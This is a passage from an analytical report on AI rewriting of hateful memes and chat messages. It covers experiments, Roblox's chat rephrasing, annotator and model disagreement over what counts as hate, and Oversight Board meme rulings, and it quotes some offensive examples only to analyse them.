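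Pabian, however, showed online hate speech to 633 people aged 18 to 25, who found it just as offensive with a moral excuse as without one and were just as inclined to intervene. People who shared the targeted characteristic found it more offensive. These results are compatible with those of Bursztyn and colleagues, since a message can remain offensive even when its author faces fewer consequences, and a moral excuse alone is a weaker justification than scientific evidence.

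The best data on persuasion come from Röttger and colleagues, who showed paragraphs from their main study to 7,996 new readers. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed them only slightly. In a separate game with real money, readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more. The paragraphs were about mainstream British politics, so the result can't be applied directly to hateful content. But it suggests that a rewrite could make a bad argument slightly more convincing, with a larger effect the more it changes how the author comes across.

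Nobody has yet shown that a civil version of a hateful claim persuades more people than the crude version, but there is decent evidence that it looks less hateful and that its author faces milder consequences. Both risks arise only if the claim survives the rewrite. A correction that removes the crude language but keeps the claim could therefore be worse than none, and a system that can't remove the claim would do better to report that than to polish the wording. Jokes may add another risk, since the disparagement-humour experiments suggest that people judge a funny insult less critically than a serious one.

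### Politer and further apart

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compares millions of comments in Reddit's largest political community before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Toxicity fell by enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile. Meanwhile, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, by enough to put a typical author among the most extreme 30% of their own side. The researchers measured political slant by how closely a comment's phrases matched those of each party in the 2021 record of Congress.

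If ChatGPT caused both changes, this is roughly what critics of polite rewriting expect: the hostility goes but the division deepens. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that language models tend to produce replies that agree with whatever they are responding to. Comments that looked AI-assisted echoed the post above them, and since people mostly reply to their own side, this pushed the two sides apart.

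This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Reddit users were not randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, so anything else that changed around the time of its release could have contributed, including the American midterm elections held that month. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that count against the elections and a general trend on Reddit as explanations, but no checks can exclude every other cause, such as a change in who was commenting or in how strictly moderators worked. The researchers also could not see who used ChatGPT. They inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was, but a careful human writer's comments can show the same signs.

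Wang and colleagues also found that toxicity fell among comments that appeared to be entirely human. They take this to mean that civility spread from AI-assisted comments to the rest of the conversation, but the same drop would be expected if something other than ChatGPT had made the forum calmer. And in the randomised gun chats, where politer wording was the only difference between groups, it did not push people's views further apart.

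### Rewrites the author never approved

Most of this evidence applies to rewriting before posting. In the Twitter experiment and the gun chats, writers decided what to send. The British writers could also edit the AI's paragraphs, and the main comparison excluded any they liked less than their own. The results may not carry over to rewriting in transit, because the writers' choices helped produce them. In Argyle and colleagues' gun chats, partners never saw the suggestions that writers rejected. A platform that imposed its rewrites would also send those suggestions, which are probably the ones that fitted worst.

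The British writers rarely edited a text that made them look more extreme, so their approval didn't guarantee that it was accurate. But having to approve the text let them stop a rewrite they thought was wrong, and they knew what they had said. If a message is changed after it is sent, the sender may get a friendly answer to a question they didn't ask, or a friend may wrongly think their views have softened.

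Park and colleagues did test rewriting Korean comments in softer words without the commenters' approval, but the commenters took no part in the study, which measured only the moderators. There seems to be no experiment on how people react when a platform changes their words without asking. They might accept it, leave, or start writing insults that the software can't detect. Some might become ruder because they know the software will soften what they write. It is also unknown whether readers who see a notice that a message has been altered imagine something worse than the original.

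Researchers already have tools for testing how rewriting affects readers. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents a browser extension that can send social media posts to a language model and display the rewritten text in their place, with or without telling the reader. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes another extension, for Reddit, and reports a trial in which 219 people looked at posts and then said whether anything had seemed unusual. Some of them knew beforehand that the posts might have been altered. With either tool, researchers could randomly assign readers to see original memes, corrected memes, or corrected memes with a notice, and then measure their mood, their beliefs about the targeted group and their opinion of the author.

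The effect on authors is harder to study than the effect on readers, because both extensions change only the reader's screen and give authors nothing to react to. An experiment on authors would have to alter what they send and then tell them. Roblox already does this with its players' chat, and could compare players whose messages it rewrites with players whose messages it blocks.

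## Systems in use: what platforms have tried

Roblox appears not to have published such a comparison or an error rate for its rewriting. Its chat is still the most useful case to study, because the company alters people's messages after they send them and has described how. It also does so on a large scale. About 144 million people use Roblox each day, according to The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026), and many of them are children.

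### From hashmarks to new wording

Roblox's filter replaced forbidden text with a row of hashmarks until 5 March 2026, when the company announced a change. Hashmarks are safe but unhelpful in a game. In Roblox's example, a player types "There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" and the friend in danger sees only "###########".

This example is harder to correct than "Hurry tf up!", where deleting two letters is enough. Deleting both rude words here leaves "There's a monster on your", so the software has to recognise the original's last word as a respelled body part and find another way to say that the monster is right behind the friend.

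Roblox describes a filter with three components that detects violating messages before the system can reword them. A set of rules blocks particular content and can respond within minutes to outside events. Small specialised models, trained from a larger one on real and simulated messages, look for specific kinds of violation. When their results are uncertain, the message goes to a very large model, which reasons better but would be too slow to check every message.

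When Roblox rewords a chat message, everyone in the chat sees the new wording and a notice of the change, but only the sender sees what was not allowed. The feature works only in chat inside games, between players who have passed an age check and are in similar age groups, or who are "Trusted Connections". The age groups are fairly wide. Players aged 13 to 15 can chat with anyone from 9 to 17, according to a letter from Roblox to Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

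### The 5% and 6% belong to something else

In its announcement, Roblox reports a 5% fall in filtered messages and a 6% fall in consequences from abuse reports. Both figures come from 2025 experiments with warnings and time-outs, before the platform had rephrasing, so they don't measure its effect. Roblox also reports a twentyfold reduction in missed cases for its improved filter, but that figure concerns personal information such as phone numbers.

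None of these figures measures how often the software changes a player's meaning or rewrites a message that broke no rule. Roblox acknowledges that "we won't always rephrase things perfectly" and expects the tool to get better at preserving tone and context.

The count of filtered messages would also be a poor test of rephrasing. If Roblox stopped counting reworded messages as filtered, the number would fall even if players swore as much as ever. Roblox still records each original as a violation, so it could count violations per player instead. It could also show a sample of senders what their friends received and ask whether it matched what they meant.

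*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, gives some idea of how often the filter blocked text before rephrasing was introduced. The researchers recorded public chat in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and used text recognition to extract about two million messages. The filter had put hashmarks in 88,273 of them, or about 4%. Rephrasing would have applied to fewer messages, since the hashmarks also covered other violations, but even 1% of the chat on a platform this size is a lot of rewriting.

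Kaushik and colleagues also found many unsafe messages that got past the filter, including racist abuse. Players respelled words, used code words or split a message over several lines, and some adjusted their tricks after the filter caught them. Roblox says its newer filter is better at recognising such tricks. But a rewriter can only act on what the filter catches, and abuse that builds up over a conversation may have no single message that needs rewording.

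### Rewriting that nobody notices

The technology writer Glyn Moody objected to Roblox's chat-rephrasing feature within weeks of its launch. In Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat*, he grants that parents may like it but calls it "a dangerous proof of concept". He imagines Chinese AI systems rewording social media posts to promote "social harmony", changing details as well as tone. In his scenario, other people might see only the new version while the author still saw the original and never found out about the change.

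He cites Chinese chatbots, which censor their own answers without acknowledging it, as evidence that this is already close. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot that avoids a question is not attributing words to users that they didn't write. But going from one to the other is not technically difficult.

Roblox can reply that it notifies everyone. This matters a good deal because a sender who knows about the change can try to correct a bad rewrite, and the other players know that the wording may not be the sender's own. The practice Moody describes is different because it depends on secrecy.

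The reply works better as a defense of Roblox than as an answer to Moody, who quotes the notice in his article and worries about others who might copy the technique. A government or company that wanted to rewrite text covertly could use the same kind of software without the notice.

Even on Roblox, the notice is useful only if it appears every time and shows senders the text that others received, so that they can correct it. The company also has to keep the original message. One reader commenting on Moody's article pointed out that software could turn a harmless message into a threat as easily as the reverse, and that the logs would then contain the altered version.

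A harder problem is that other players never see what the software removed. They would see the same notice whether it had removed a swear word or a complaint about Roblox. They have to trust that the company follows its published rule, and an outsider could check this only by comparing a sample of original messages with their rewrites. Roblox appears to have published no such audit. It consulted its Teen Council and quotes two members who approve, but they are not much of a check because the company chose them as advisers and quoted them in its own announcement.

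Roblox has also begun testing a more drastic change, in which software replaces everyone's words at once. Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Tests New AI Chat Summaries to Improve Child Safety Online* (2026) reports that players outside a conversation's age group can read an AI summary of it instead of seeing padlock icons. Players can opt out of having their words included in the summary. The announcement of rephrasing offers no such choice, although it promises "additional controls" in future. Letting players choose hashmarks over rewording would be an easy improvement, since some people would rather have a message blocked than be misquoted.

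### Why Arabic chat is still off

Rephrasing is available in every language that Roblox's automatic translation tools support, but Roblox has not published how well it works in each one. Chat itself is unavailable in much of the Middle East. In September 2025, Roblox suspended it in countries including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates under an agreement with telecom regulators (The National, *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East*, 2025). More than a year later, *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported that Roblox still could not moderate Arabic chat effectively and that chat in the Emirates was still disabled.

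Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told The National in April 2026 that the company wanted models that understood everyday Arabic, "the way children actually speak", as well as the formal language. Ibrahim (2026), in *حسابات جديدة للأطفال تربط المحتوى والتواصل بالعمر الحقيقي* ("New accounts for children link content and communication to real age"), lists seven reasons Roblox gave for keeping chat features off. Two concerned safety, one was regulatory and four were technical, including the number of dialects and differences in cultural context. The company's regional manager, Mohamed El Sheakh, gave no date for restoring chat when interviewed for PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off"* (2026).

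El Sheakh said that Arabic moderation must first come closer to the English standard, and cited a detection rate of 98%. That figure comes from Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2025), which reports that the system catches 98% of attempts to give away personal information in English. It doesn't measure how well the system detects swearing or hate, or how many harmless messages it stops by mistake. Finding a phone number is also a much more clearly defined task than recognising an insult in a dialect.

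For Roblox, the obstacle in Arabic may be detection more than rewriting. GPT-5 and Gemini rewrote Arabic posts well for El-Haj, even in regional varieties, but El-Haj gave them only posts already known to be harmful. Roblox has to find the offending messages among millions of ordinary ones, in children's spelling, while a game is going on.

A meme corrector would face the same difficulty. If a platform offered correction only in languages where its detector worked well, an English speaker might have a meme reworded, while an Arabic speaker might have the same meme removed or be unable to post it at all. Roblox's choice in the Middle East is the most cautious for child safety, but it also silences every player who would not have said anything rude.

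### Nextdoor, Bleep and a filter on a chip

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, lets authors decide whether to soften their comments. *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023) introduced the company's writing assistant, which is built on ChatGPT. If someone drafts a comment that looks unkind, a "Kindness Reminder" appears before they post it, and the assistant suggests a gentler version. The author can edit the suggestion, or ignore it and post the original.

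Nextdoor reports that in 2023, 36% of people who got a reminder, with or without AI, revised or withheld their message. Of those shown AI wording, 26% adopted it. The reminders reduced the creation of rule-breaking content by 15%. The 36% is close to the 31% of prompted tweets that users revised or cancelled in the Twitter experiment, which suggested no wording. Because the 36% and the 15% cover both kinds of reminder, they don't isolate the effect of the AI suggestions. The 26% measures only how often people accepted the AI wording, and some may have done so simply because it was offered.

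It is also far below the two-thirds of suggestions that writers accepted in the gun-control chats, perhaps because someone annoyed with a neighbour is less open to help than a study volunteer.

Intel's Bleep gave control to the listener. Intel presented it at a games industry conference in 2021 as software that detects abuse in voice chat and blanks it out. According to AI Business' *Intel will allow gamers to choose how many toxic slurs they want*, it filters speech only for the person using it. It had separate settings for nine kinds of abuse, including misogyny, racism and xenophobia, name-calling and swearing. Vice's *Intel's Dystopian Anti-Harassment AI Lets Users Opt In for Some Racism* describes sliders running from "none" to "all", and a separate on-off switch for the N-word.

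Every filter has a threshold, and usually a developer sets it where users can't see it. Bleep gave users a version of that choice through an on-screen slider for racism, but somebody at Intel still had to decide which racist remarks were mild enough to count as "some".

Bleep also avoided misquotation, because a gap in the sound indicates only that something is missing. But any useful information in the blanked part is lost too, as with Roblox's hashmarks. PC Gamer's *Intel will launch its anti-toxicity voice chat AI in beta* reported plans for a public test, but Intel appears to have published no results on accuracy or on whether players felt better.

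A filter can run on a player's own machine without the player controlling it. AMD's *The NPU Does the Work. Your Game Never Feels It* (2026) promotes CtrlVox, a plug-in by the company Databiomes that checks voice and text chat on the player's computer and stops harmful content before it reaches anyone else. Game studios build it into their games. This improves privacy because speech doesn't have to go to a remote server, but the arrangement is closer to moderation in transit than to Bleep. AMD, which sells the chips, reports that a decision takes about 0.7 seconds but gives no accuracy figure.

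### Why a swear word is easier than a meme

None of these systems changes pictures, and players can't send memes in Roblox chat because it doesn't allow images. Even apart from the picture, Roblox's task differs from meme correction. In "Hurry tf up!", the only offensive part is "tf", which adds force to the request. Without it, the friend would still understand the request.

The bridge meme contains no offensive word. If a player typed "Karvonians build everything this fkng way", a rewriter that dealt only with profanity would remove the swearing and keep the insult. Roblox has another filter for such insults. According to its help pages, Roblox rephrases profanity but blocks discriminatory speech and bullying. It therefore rewrites messages whose meaning is fairly easy to keep, but not the hateful ones that a meme corrector is meant to rewrite.

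Mistakes also do less harm in a game. If the reworded warning about the monster makes no sense, the sender can type it again, and the warning soon stops mattering. But memes get separated from their authors as people copy and share them, so a bad correction could circulate for years with nobody to explain what the original said.

Memes are less urgent than messages sent during a game, so a platform has time to show the author a correction and ask whether to post it.

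## Labelling studies and surveys: who sees hate in a meme

Even a platform that asks authors before changing their memes has to decide which memes to ask about. In a system built like Van and Wu's, that decision would depend on the definition of hate in the prompt.

### The definition in the prompt

Van and Wu's 2023 detection prompt reuses Kiela and colleagues' list of protected characteristics and their rule that mocking a hate crime also counts as hateful. In 2025, Van and Wu extended the rule to "mocking hate crime or evoking pain from historical figures" and moved it into the list of characteristics, right after disease, although neither item is a personal characteristic.

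Those extra words can change how a meme is labelled. Suppose someone posts a portrait of a Karvonian general who starved a rival's city into surrender, with the caption "Me guarding the last slice of pizza". Under the 2023 wording, the meme is harmless because it attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. Under the 2025 wording, a model could reasonably classify it as evoking pain from a historical figure and send it for rewriting.

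Neither of Van and Wu's prompts lists age or political belief, so "Pensioners build everything this way" and "Liberals build everything this way" would pass both. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), by contrast, presents another meme dataset that has a category for politics. The prompts also leave out the exception that Kiela and colleagues made for attacks on terrorist organisations, so the model has no instruction for classifying those.

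One meme in the Facebook collection shows a dog with the caption "Bruce Jenner's cat", which uses the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender American celebrity. GPT-4o put the probability that it was hateful at 0.7 because it indirectly mocks gender identity. If the definition's list did not include "gender identity", the meme would be a rude joke about a famous person, which the definition allows.

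Sometimes a model labels a meme hateful only after it is given the definition. In 2023, Van and Wu showed LLaVA a picture of two people laughing, captioned "Laughs in majority of US crime rate". When they simply asked whether it was hateful, LLaVA described it as playful. When they told it to consider the picture and the text separately, it still described the meme as a lighthearted joke. Once they added the definition and the criteria for applying it, LLaVA gave a probability of 1 that the meme was hateful. They chose this example to show that their prompt worked, so it isn't evidence of how often a definition changes the answer. But only the instructions differed between attempts, so whoever writes the prompt is setting policy on what counts as hateful.

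### How far people agree

Kiela and colleagues had their annotators trained for four hours, followed by three practice rounds with feedback. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.684, which the paper calls moderate. Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by luck:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two people agree, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 memes and agree on 84. If each calls half of them hateful, they would agree on 50 by chance, so *κ* = (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68, about the level in the Facebook study. If each calls only ten hateful, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), because both usually answer "harmless", so *κ* = (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11.

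A different set of trained annotators later labelled the final test set and matched the official answers 84.7% of the time, even though the team had already discarded any meme on which its experts could not agree. GPT-4o's 75.5% on the same collection should be compared with that 84.7%, not with 100%, because a model with a perfect score would match one team's decisions more closely than other trained people do.

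Agreement is lower when the annotators come from different countries and have less training. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a collection of English posts that people in five countries labelled. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) does the same with memes, translated so that everyone could read them in their own language. In both studies at least five people from each country labelled each item, and the majority decided that country's label.

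| | Lee and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 posts | 300 memes |
| Countries | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US | China, Germany, India, Mexico, US |
| Annotators | 1,061 | 445 |
| Same label in all five countries | 56% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 79% | 74% |
| Lowest agreement | 74% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (India and US) |
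| Agreement between random mixed groups | 81% | 79% |
| Chance-corrected agreement within a country | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.47 |

The last row uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters. If half the items are hateful, a value of 0.4 means that two people from the same country agree about 70% of the time. A good deal of the disagreement is therefore between compatriots. The random groups point the same way, since they agreed with each other only two to five points more often than countries did. (That comparison somewhat understates the effect of culture, because the random groups were themselves mixtures of nationalities.)

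Culture does matter for particular memes. In the study by Bui and colleagues, only the German annotators judged a meme reading "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them about sexual offences, and a bitter argument over refugees. Someone who has never heard of this sees a joke about a party. On memes about transgender people, American and Chinese labels matched only 42% of the time, although this was one of 15 topics and included few memes. Bui and colleagues also picked topics on which they expected cultures to differ, so everyday memes would probably cause less disagreement.

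Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts to find out why labels differed between countries. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. This is a problem for meme correction because memes are so often sarcastic. The two researchers who categorised the reasons agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.556) before discussing their differences.

Annotators' beliefs can affect their ratings more than their background does. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and 173 rate a set of 571. In the first group, the higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found posts that were prejudiced against Black people. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Race made much less difference. Black participants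 gave the same posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants gave them 3.59. A company that recruits annotators by race without asking about their views may therefore get less variety of opinion than it expects.

### Models disagree as well

Letting a model decide does not remove the disagreement, because the platform still has to choose a model. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on the same set of more than 1.3 million sentences, which they built by filling templates such as "All [group] are [insult]" with 125 groups.

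On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, where 1 is the most hateful. For insults to "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The scores exaggerate the disagreement a little because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a sentence scoring 0.5 would be flagged only by OpenAI's. Scores were closer for race, gender and sexual orientation than for class or education. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate, and a shared definition might have made the language models' scores more similar.

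These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer papers still report the problem. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models have no single, stable notion of hate speech. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) argues that differences between models come from "censorship-as-deployed", the restrictions on a model in actual use, and that safety training alone does not explain them.

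Models' verdicts also match some groups' labels more closely than others'. Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models in 50 combinations of model, language and type of input, and the verdicts matched American labels best in 42 of them. The best model matched 76% of American labels and 63% of Indian ones. For English posts, GPT-4 matched 81% of American labels and 75% of Singaporean ones. Lee and colleagues tried to correct this by asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", but the match with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73%.

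*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* uses three vision-language models as annotators, which is cheap and fast. But if the models' labels all reflect an American view of what is hateful, their agreement will look like reliability, and detectors trained on those labels will reproduce that view.

### False alarms that nobody sees

The errors affect some groups more than others. In Sap and colleagues' larger set of posts, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was wider for posts with a reclaimed slur, a word that the people it once insulted now use among themselves. Sap and colleagues also found signs that Perspective tracked white annotators' ratings of the dialect more closely than Black annotators' ratings, though the difference was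 small and could be due to chance. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services flag both too much and too little when speech is about particular groups or when language varies.

Slurs are difficult because the right answer depends on who is speaking. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that call a group "great people" but use a slur for its name. For slurs against Black people, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores of 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. A filter that scores like Claude will flag friends teasing each other, and one that scores like OpenAI's service will miss insults phrased as compliments. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity changed some verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their verdicts less.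 Information about the speaker should help, and a changed verdict isn't always a mistake, since a reclaimed slur means something different when a stranger uses it. But there is little reason to think that the models change their verdicts in the right cases.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 memes are hateful, and that a detector is right 85% of the time about both hateful and harmless memes, which is roughly as accurate as the Facebook annotators. It would catch 85 hateful memes but also flag 1,485 harmless ones, so about 19 of every 20 memes it corrected would be harmless. A real system should do better, because ordinary memes are easier to judge than a test set designed to fool detectors, but it would have to be far more accurate for correct detections to outnumber false alarms.

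Suppose a Karvonian posts the bridge photo for friends at home with the caption "We Karvonians build everything this way", and the detector flags it. If the platform removes the meme, she notices, complains and perhaps wins an appeal, and the platform can count the mistake. If the platform silently replaces the caption with the line about the group project, she may never find out, and her friends just see a weak joke. The platform gets no complaint, and its figures improve. Mistakes are also hard to detect when a post in dialect is rewritten in standard English. The new text reads fluently and passes the toxicity check, and the only sign of a mistake is that the author doesn't talk like that.

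Explaining the problem to the meme's author avoids this, because the author can see when the reason given is silly. Rizwan, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *PEST*, describe a system that detects a hateful meme and, before it is posted, writes a message explaining why it is unsuitable to share. The example messages came from a team of six researchers aged 21 to 30, and pairs of researchers who checked the finished annotations had a kappa of 0.932. That is far above the Facebook figure, but they were checking explanations for memes that already had labels, which is easier than deciding whether a meme is hateful. People of similar age and training may also find the same things obvious.

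### Who the public thinks should decide

Surveys can show whom people would trust to decide which memes are hateful, but they can't establish which memes are. *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, a 2024 Reuters Institute survey in eight countries, found that a majority preferred platforms to governments, the only two options respondents were given.

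The majority disappears when respondents have more options. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) and the University of Oxford published a survey of more than 13,500 people in ten countries in February 2025, according to heise online's *Social media*. Respondents chose who should be mainly responsible for a safe environment on social media. Cherwell (2025), an Oxford student newspaper, reports that 39% of respondents in Brazil, Germany and the UK named the platforms. In Germany and France, 37% named governments, compared with only 14% in Slovakia.

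The same survey suggests that many people would welcome milder posts. Only 17% would let users post offensive content to criticise particular groups, with national figures ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States, according to the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*. Only 20% thought rudeness was necessary to get an opinion across. But people who dislike rude posts may still object to a company rewording their own.

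In the United States, views on regulating online hate speech differ by party. In a Rasmussen poll of 1,073 likely voters in May 2026, reported by Florida Daily, 57% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris wanted the federal government to act against online hate speech, compared with 40% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. Some Americans also misunderstand the law when they answer such questions. Goldberg (2026), in *Free Speech Online*, found that fewer than half knew that the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, does not apply to private social media companies. Those who did know were far less likely to want its protections extended to social media.

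None of these surveys appears to have asked whether the groups targeted by hateful memes should have a special say, or whether anyone should rewrite posts at all.

### A written policy

The simplest remedy is to write a detailed policy, publish it and give it to the model. This lets people see the rule and argue about whether "historical figures" belongs in it. The change in LLaVA's verdict also suggests that models respond to definitions. But a policy won't make people agree. All the annotators in the two five-country studies received the United Nations' definition of hate speech but still disagreed about most of the memes and nearly half of the posts. A policy also leaves out the views of everyone who had no part in writing it.

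*xList-Hate* proposes a checklist in place of a single verdict. This is useful for automated correction because the meme's author can see which answer triggered the rewrite and dispute it.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) tries to replace the list of characteristics with a theory of what makes a meme hateful. It argues that a hateful meme must have both a presupposed context, which is an unstated assumption about who is good and who is bad, and a false claim, which either misdescribes the picture or relies on a misleading stereotype. Its main example is the caption "good guy police officer, capturing them young". When the picture shows a white officer giving a Black child a friendly handshake, the paper classes the meme as hateful, because nobody is capturing anyone and the joke depends on a stereotype about Black criminality. It classes the same caption over a picture of police dealing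 with young offenders as a legitimate viewpoint. A meme that describes a volcanic eruption as handing out baked potatoes makes a false claim without the presupposed context, so the paper classes it as dark humour.

This would be useful to a corrector, because removing either part should be enough. The caption "My group project, week nine", for example, removes the assumption about Karvonians. But it has flaws as a definition. "Karvonians out!" is a demand, so it can't be true or false, but it calls for exclusion and is plainly hateful by Kiela and colleagues' definition. Many good jokes also misdescribe their pictures on purpose. And people who believe a stereotype won't accept that it is a false claim, so people would still disagree about which memes are hateful.

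The system built on this theory reached 80.1% accuracy on the Facebook memes, against 77.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The system's language model, trained on the task, scored 79.3% by itself. Adding the part for presupposed context raised accuracy by less than 0.2 points on these memes, but by ten points on a set of memes about American politics. The system learns from the annotators' labels, so high accuracy doesn't mean the annotators were right.

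### Juries, communities and personal settings

*Jury Learning* (2022) accepts that people disagree and requires the platform to specify whose opinions count. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. A moderator then chooses a jury, for example one with several Black women on it, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When eighteen moderators of online communities tried this, their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the jury implied by the original dataset, which changed 14% of the verdicts.

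A jury used for meme correction could include the people a meme attacks, but only if members of their group had labelled some of the data. The jurors are predictions of how annotators would respond, so they can't explain or reconsider their judgments. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that choosing jurors by race or gender would miss much of the reason they disagree. A platform that wanted to rewrite memes in transit could at least require a large majority of the jury, because a bare majority would let it alter someone's words when nearly half the jury saw nothing wrong with them.

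Community rules work best for in-group jokes and reclaimed slurs, since members know what the words mean there. A forum for Karvonians could leave the bridge meme unchanged. But a forum for people who despise Karvonians could do so too, and its rules would be written by the people whose memes most need correcting. Memes also spread beyond the community they were made for, to places where its rules don't apply.

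Per-user settings, like those in Intel's Bleep or the Reddit extension described earlier, let readers who disagree about what is hateful each choose for themselves, so no public agreement is needed. But the settings still depend on a detector. If it applies American standards of hate, an Indian user who asks it to hide hateful memes will have them filtered by those standards. The settings also don't change what a Karvonian's neighbours and employer see.

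## Rulings and laws: who may alter a joke, and by what rule

If a neighbour reports the bridge meme on Facebook, the dispute can in principle reach the Oversight Board. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it may reject the Board's recommendations as long as it responds to them. The Board appears never to have ruled on an automated rewrite, but it has ruled on several memes. In some of those cases, its reasoning indicates what small edit would have made the post acceptable.

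### Two buttons and a flag

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man can't decide which of two red buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the man's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

According to the Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* decision of 2021, two moderators disagreed about which rule the meme broke. One chose hate speech and the other chose cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed the meme as cruel and insensitive content, then switched to the hate speech rule on appeal without telling the user. It objected only to the second button, which called Armenians criminals because of their ethnicity, and considered that the denial on the first button did not directly attack them.

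Facebook allowed people to repeat hate speech in order to condemn it, but argued that the sweating man might be embracing the two statements. A majority of the Board disagreed, reasoning that people generally use this cartoon to point out a contradiction, and that here it mocked a government for claiming both that the genocide never happened and that the victims deserved it. The minority found the user's intent unclear. They accepted that satire is ambiguous, but thought its target should be clear. The majority thought satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intent. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme.

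An automatic corrector that followed Facebook's analysis would have changed only the second button. If it wrote "The Armenians were victims", the man would be hesitating between denying the genocide and admitting it, so the meme would show a government with a troubled conscience. If it left the button blank, only the denial would remain. Either change would remove the sentence that Facebook found hateful, but would also spoil a joke made in support of Armenians.

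A heading such as "Ankara's official position" might have satisfied the minority and kept the contradiction, but made the joke somewhat weaker. Suggesting it to the author would have been reasonable. If Facebook had added it without asking, the company would have been deciding the question that split the Board.

The case did improve the rules. Facebook already had an exception for satire, and its public hate speech policy now includes it. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a commitment to let users explain in an appeal that an exception covers their post. But the company still makes mistakes with satire. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta removed an invented thread that made fun of Musk and reversed its decision only after the Board asked about it.

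### Memes the Board wanted removed

Another meme from 2020 showed Squidward, a children's cartoon character, presenting "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The supposed facts disputed the number of Jewish victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. Users reported it six times, but Meta left it up until the Oversight Board took the case. The user who posted it then claimed to be a comedian parodying the far right. The Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) rejects this defence. The meme repeated typical denial claims without the exaggeration expected of satire, and the user had told critics in the comments that the claims were "real history".

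Correcting this meme would leave almost nothing of the original. With true facts in the speech bubble, a cartoon character would cheerfully present a genocide, in a format that the Board's researchers had found in various antisemitic memes. The words "real history" in the author's comment would then refer to the facts he had denied, making a Holocaust denier appear to affirm them.

Two posts from before the 2024 European elections would be much easier to edit. In a meme by Confederation, a far-right Polish alliance, Prime Minister Donald Tusk looks through a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. The text attacks the EU's migration pact and uses a word for Black people that Poland's main dictionaries now label offensive. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Oversight Board wanted the meme removed but noted that Meta's rules would have allowed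 it without that word. The other post, from Germany, called migrants "gang rape specialists". Meta's rules allow such a claim about less than half of a group, and the majority gave "some immigrants are gang rapists" as an example of acceptable wording.

Replacing one word would make the first post comply with Meta's rules, and adding "some" would do the same for the second. The problem is that both edits preserve nearly all of the meaning. The Polish picture would still use a Black man to frighten voters. A corrector trained to satisfy Meta's rules might learn to put "some" before the name of every group.

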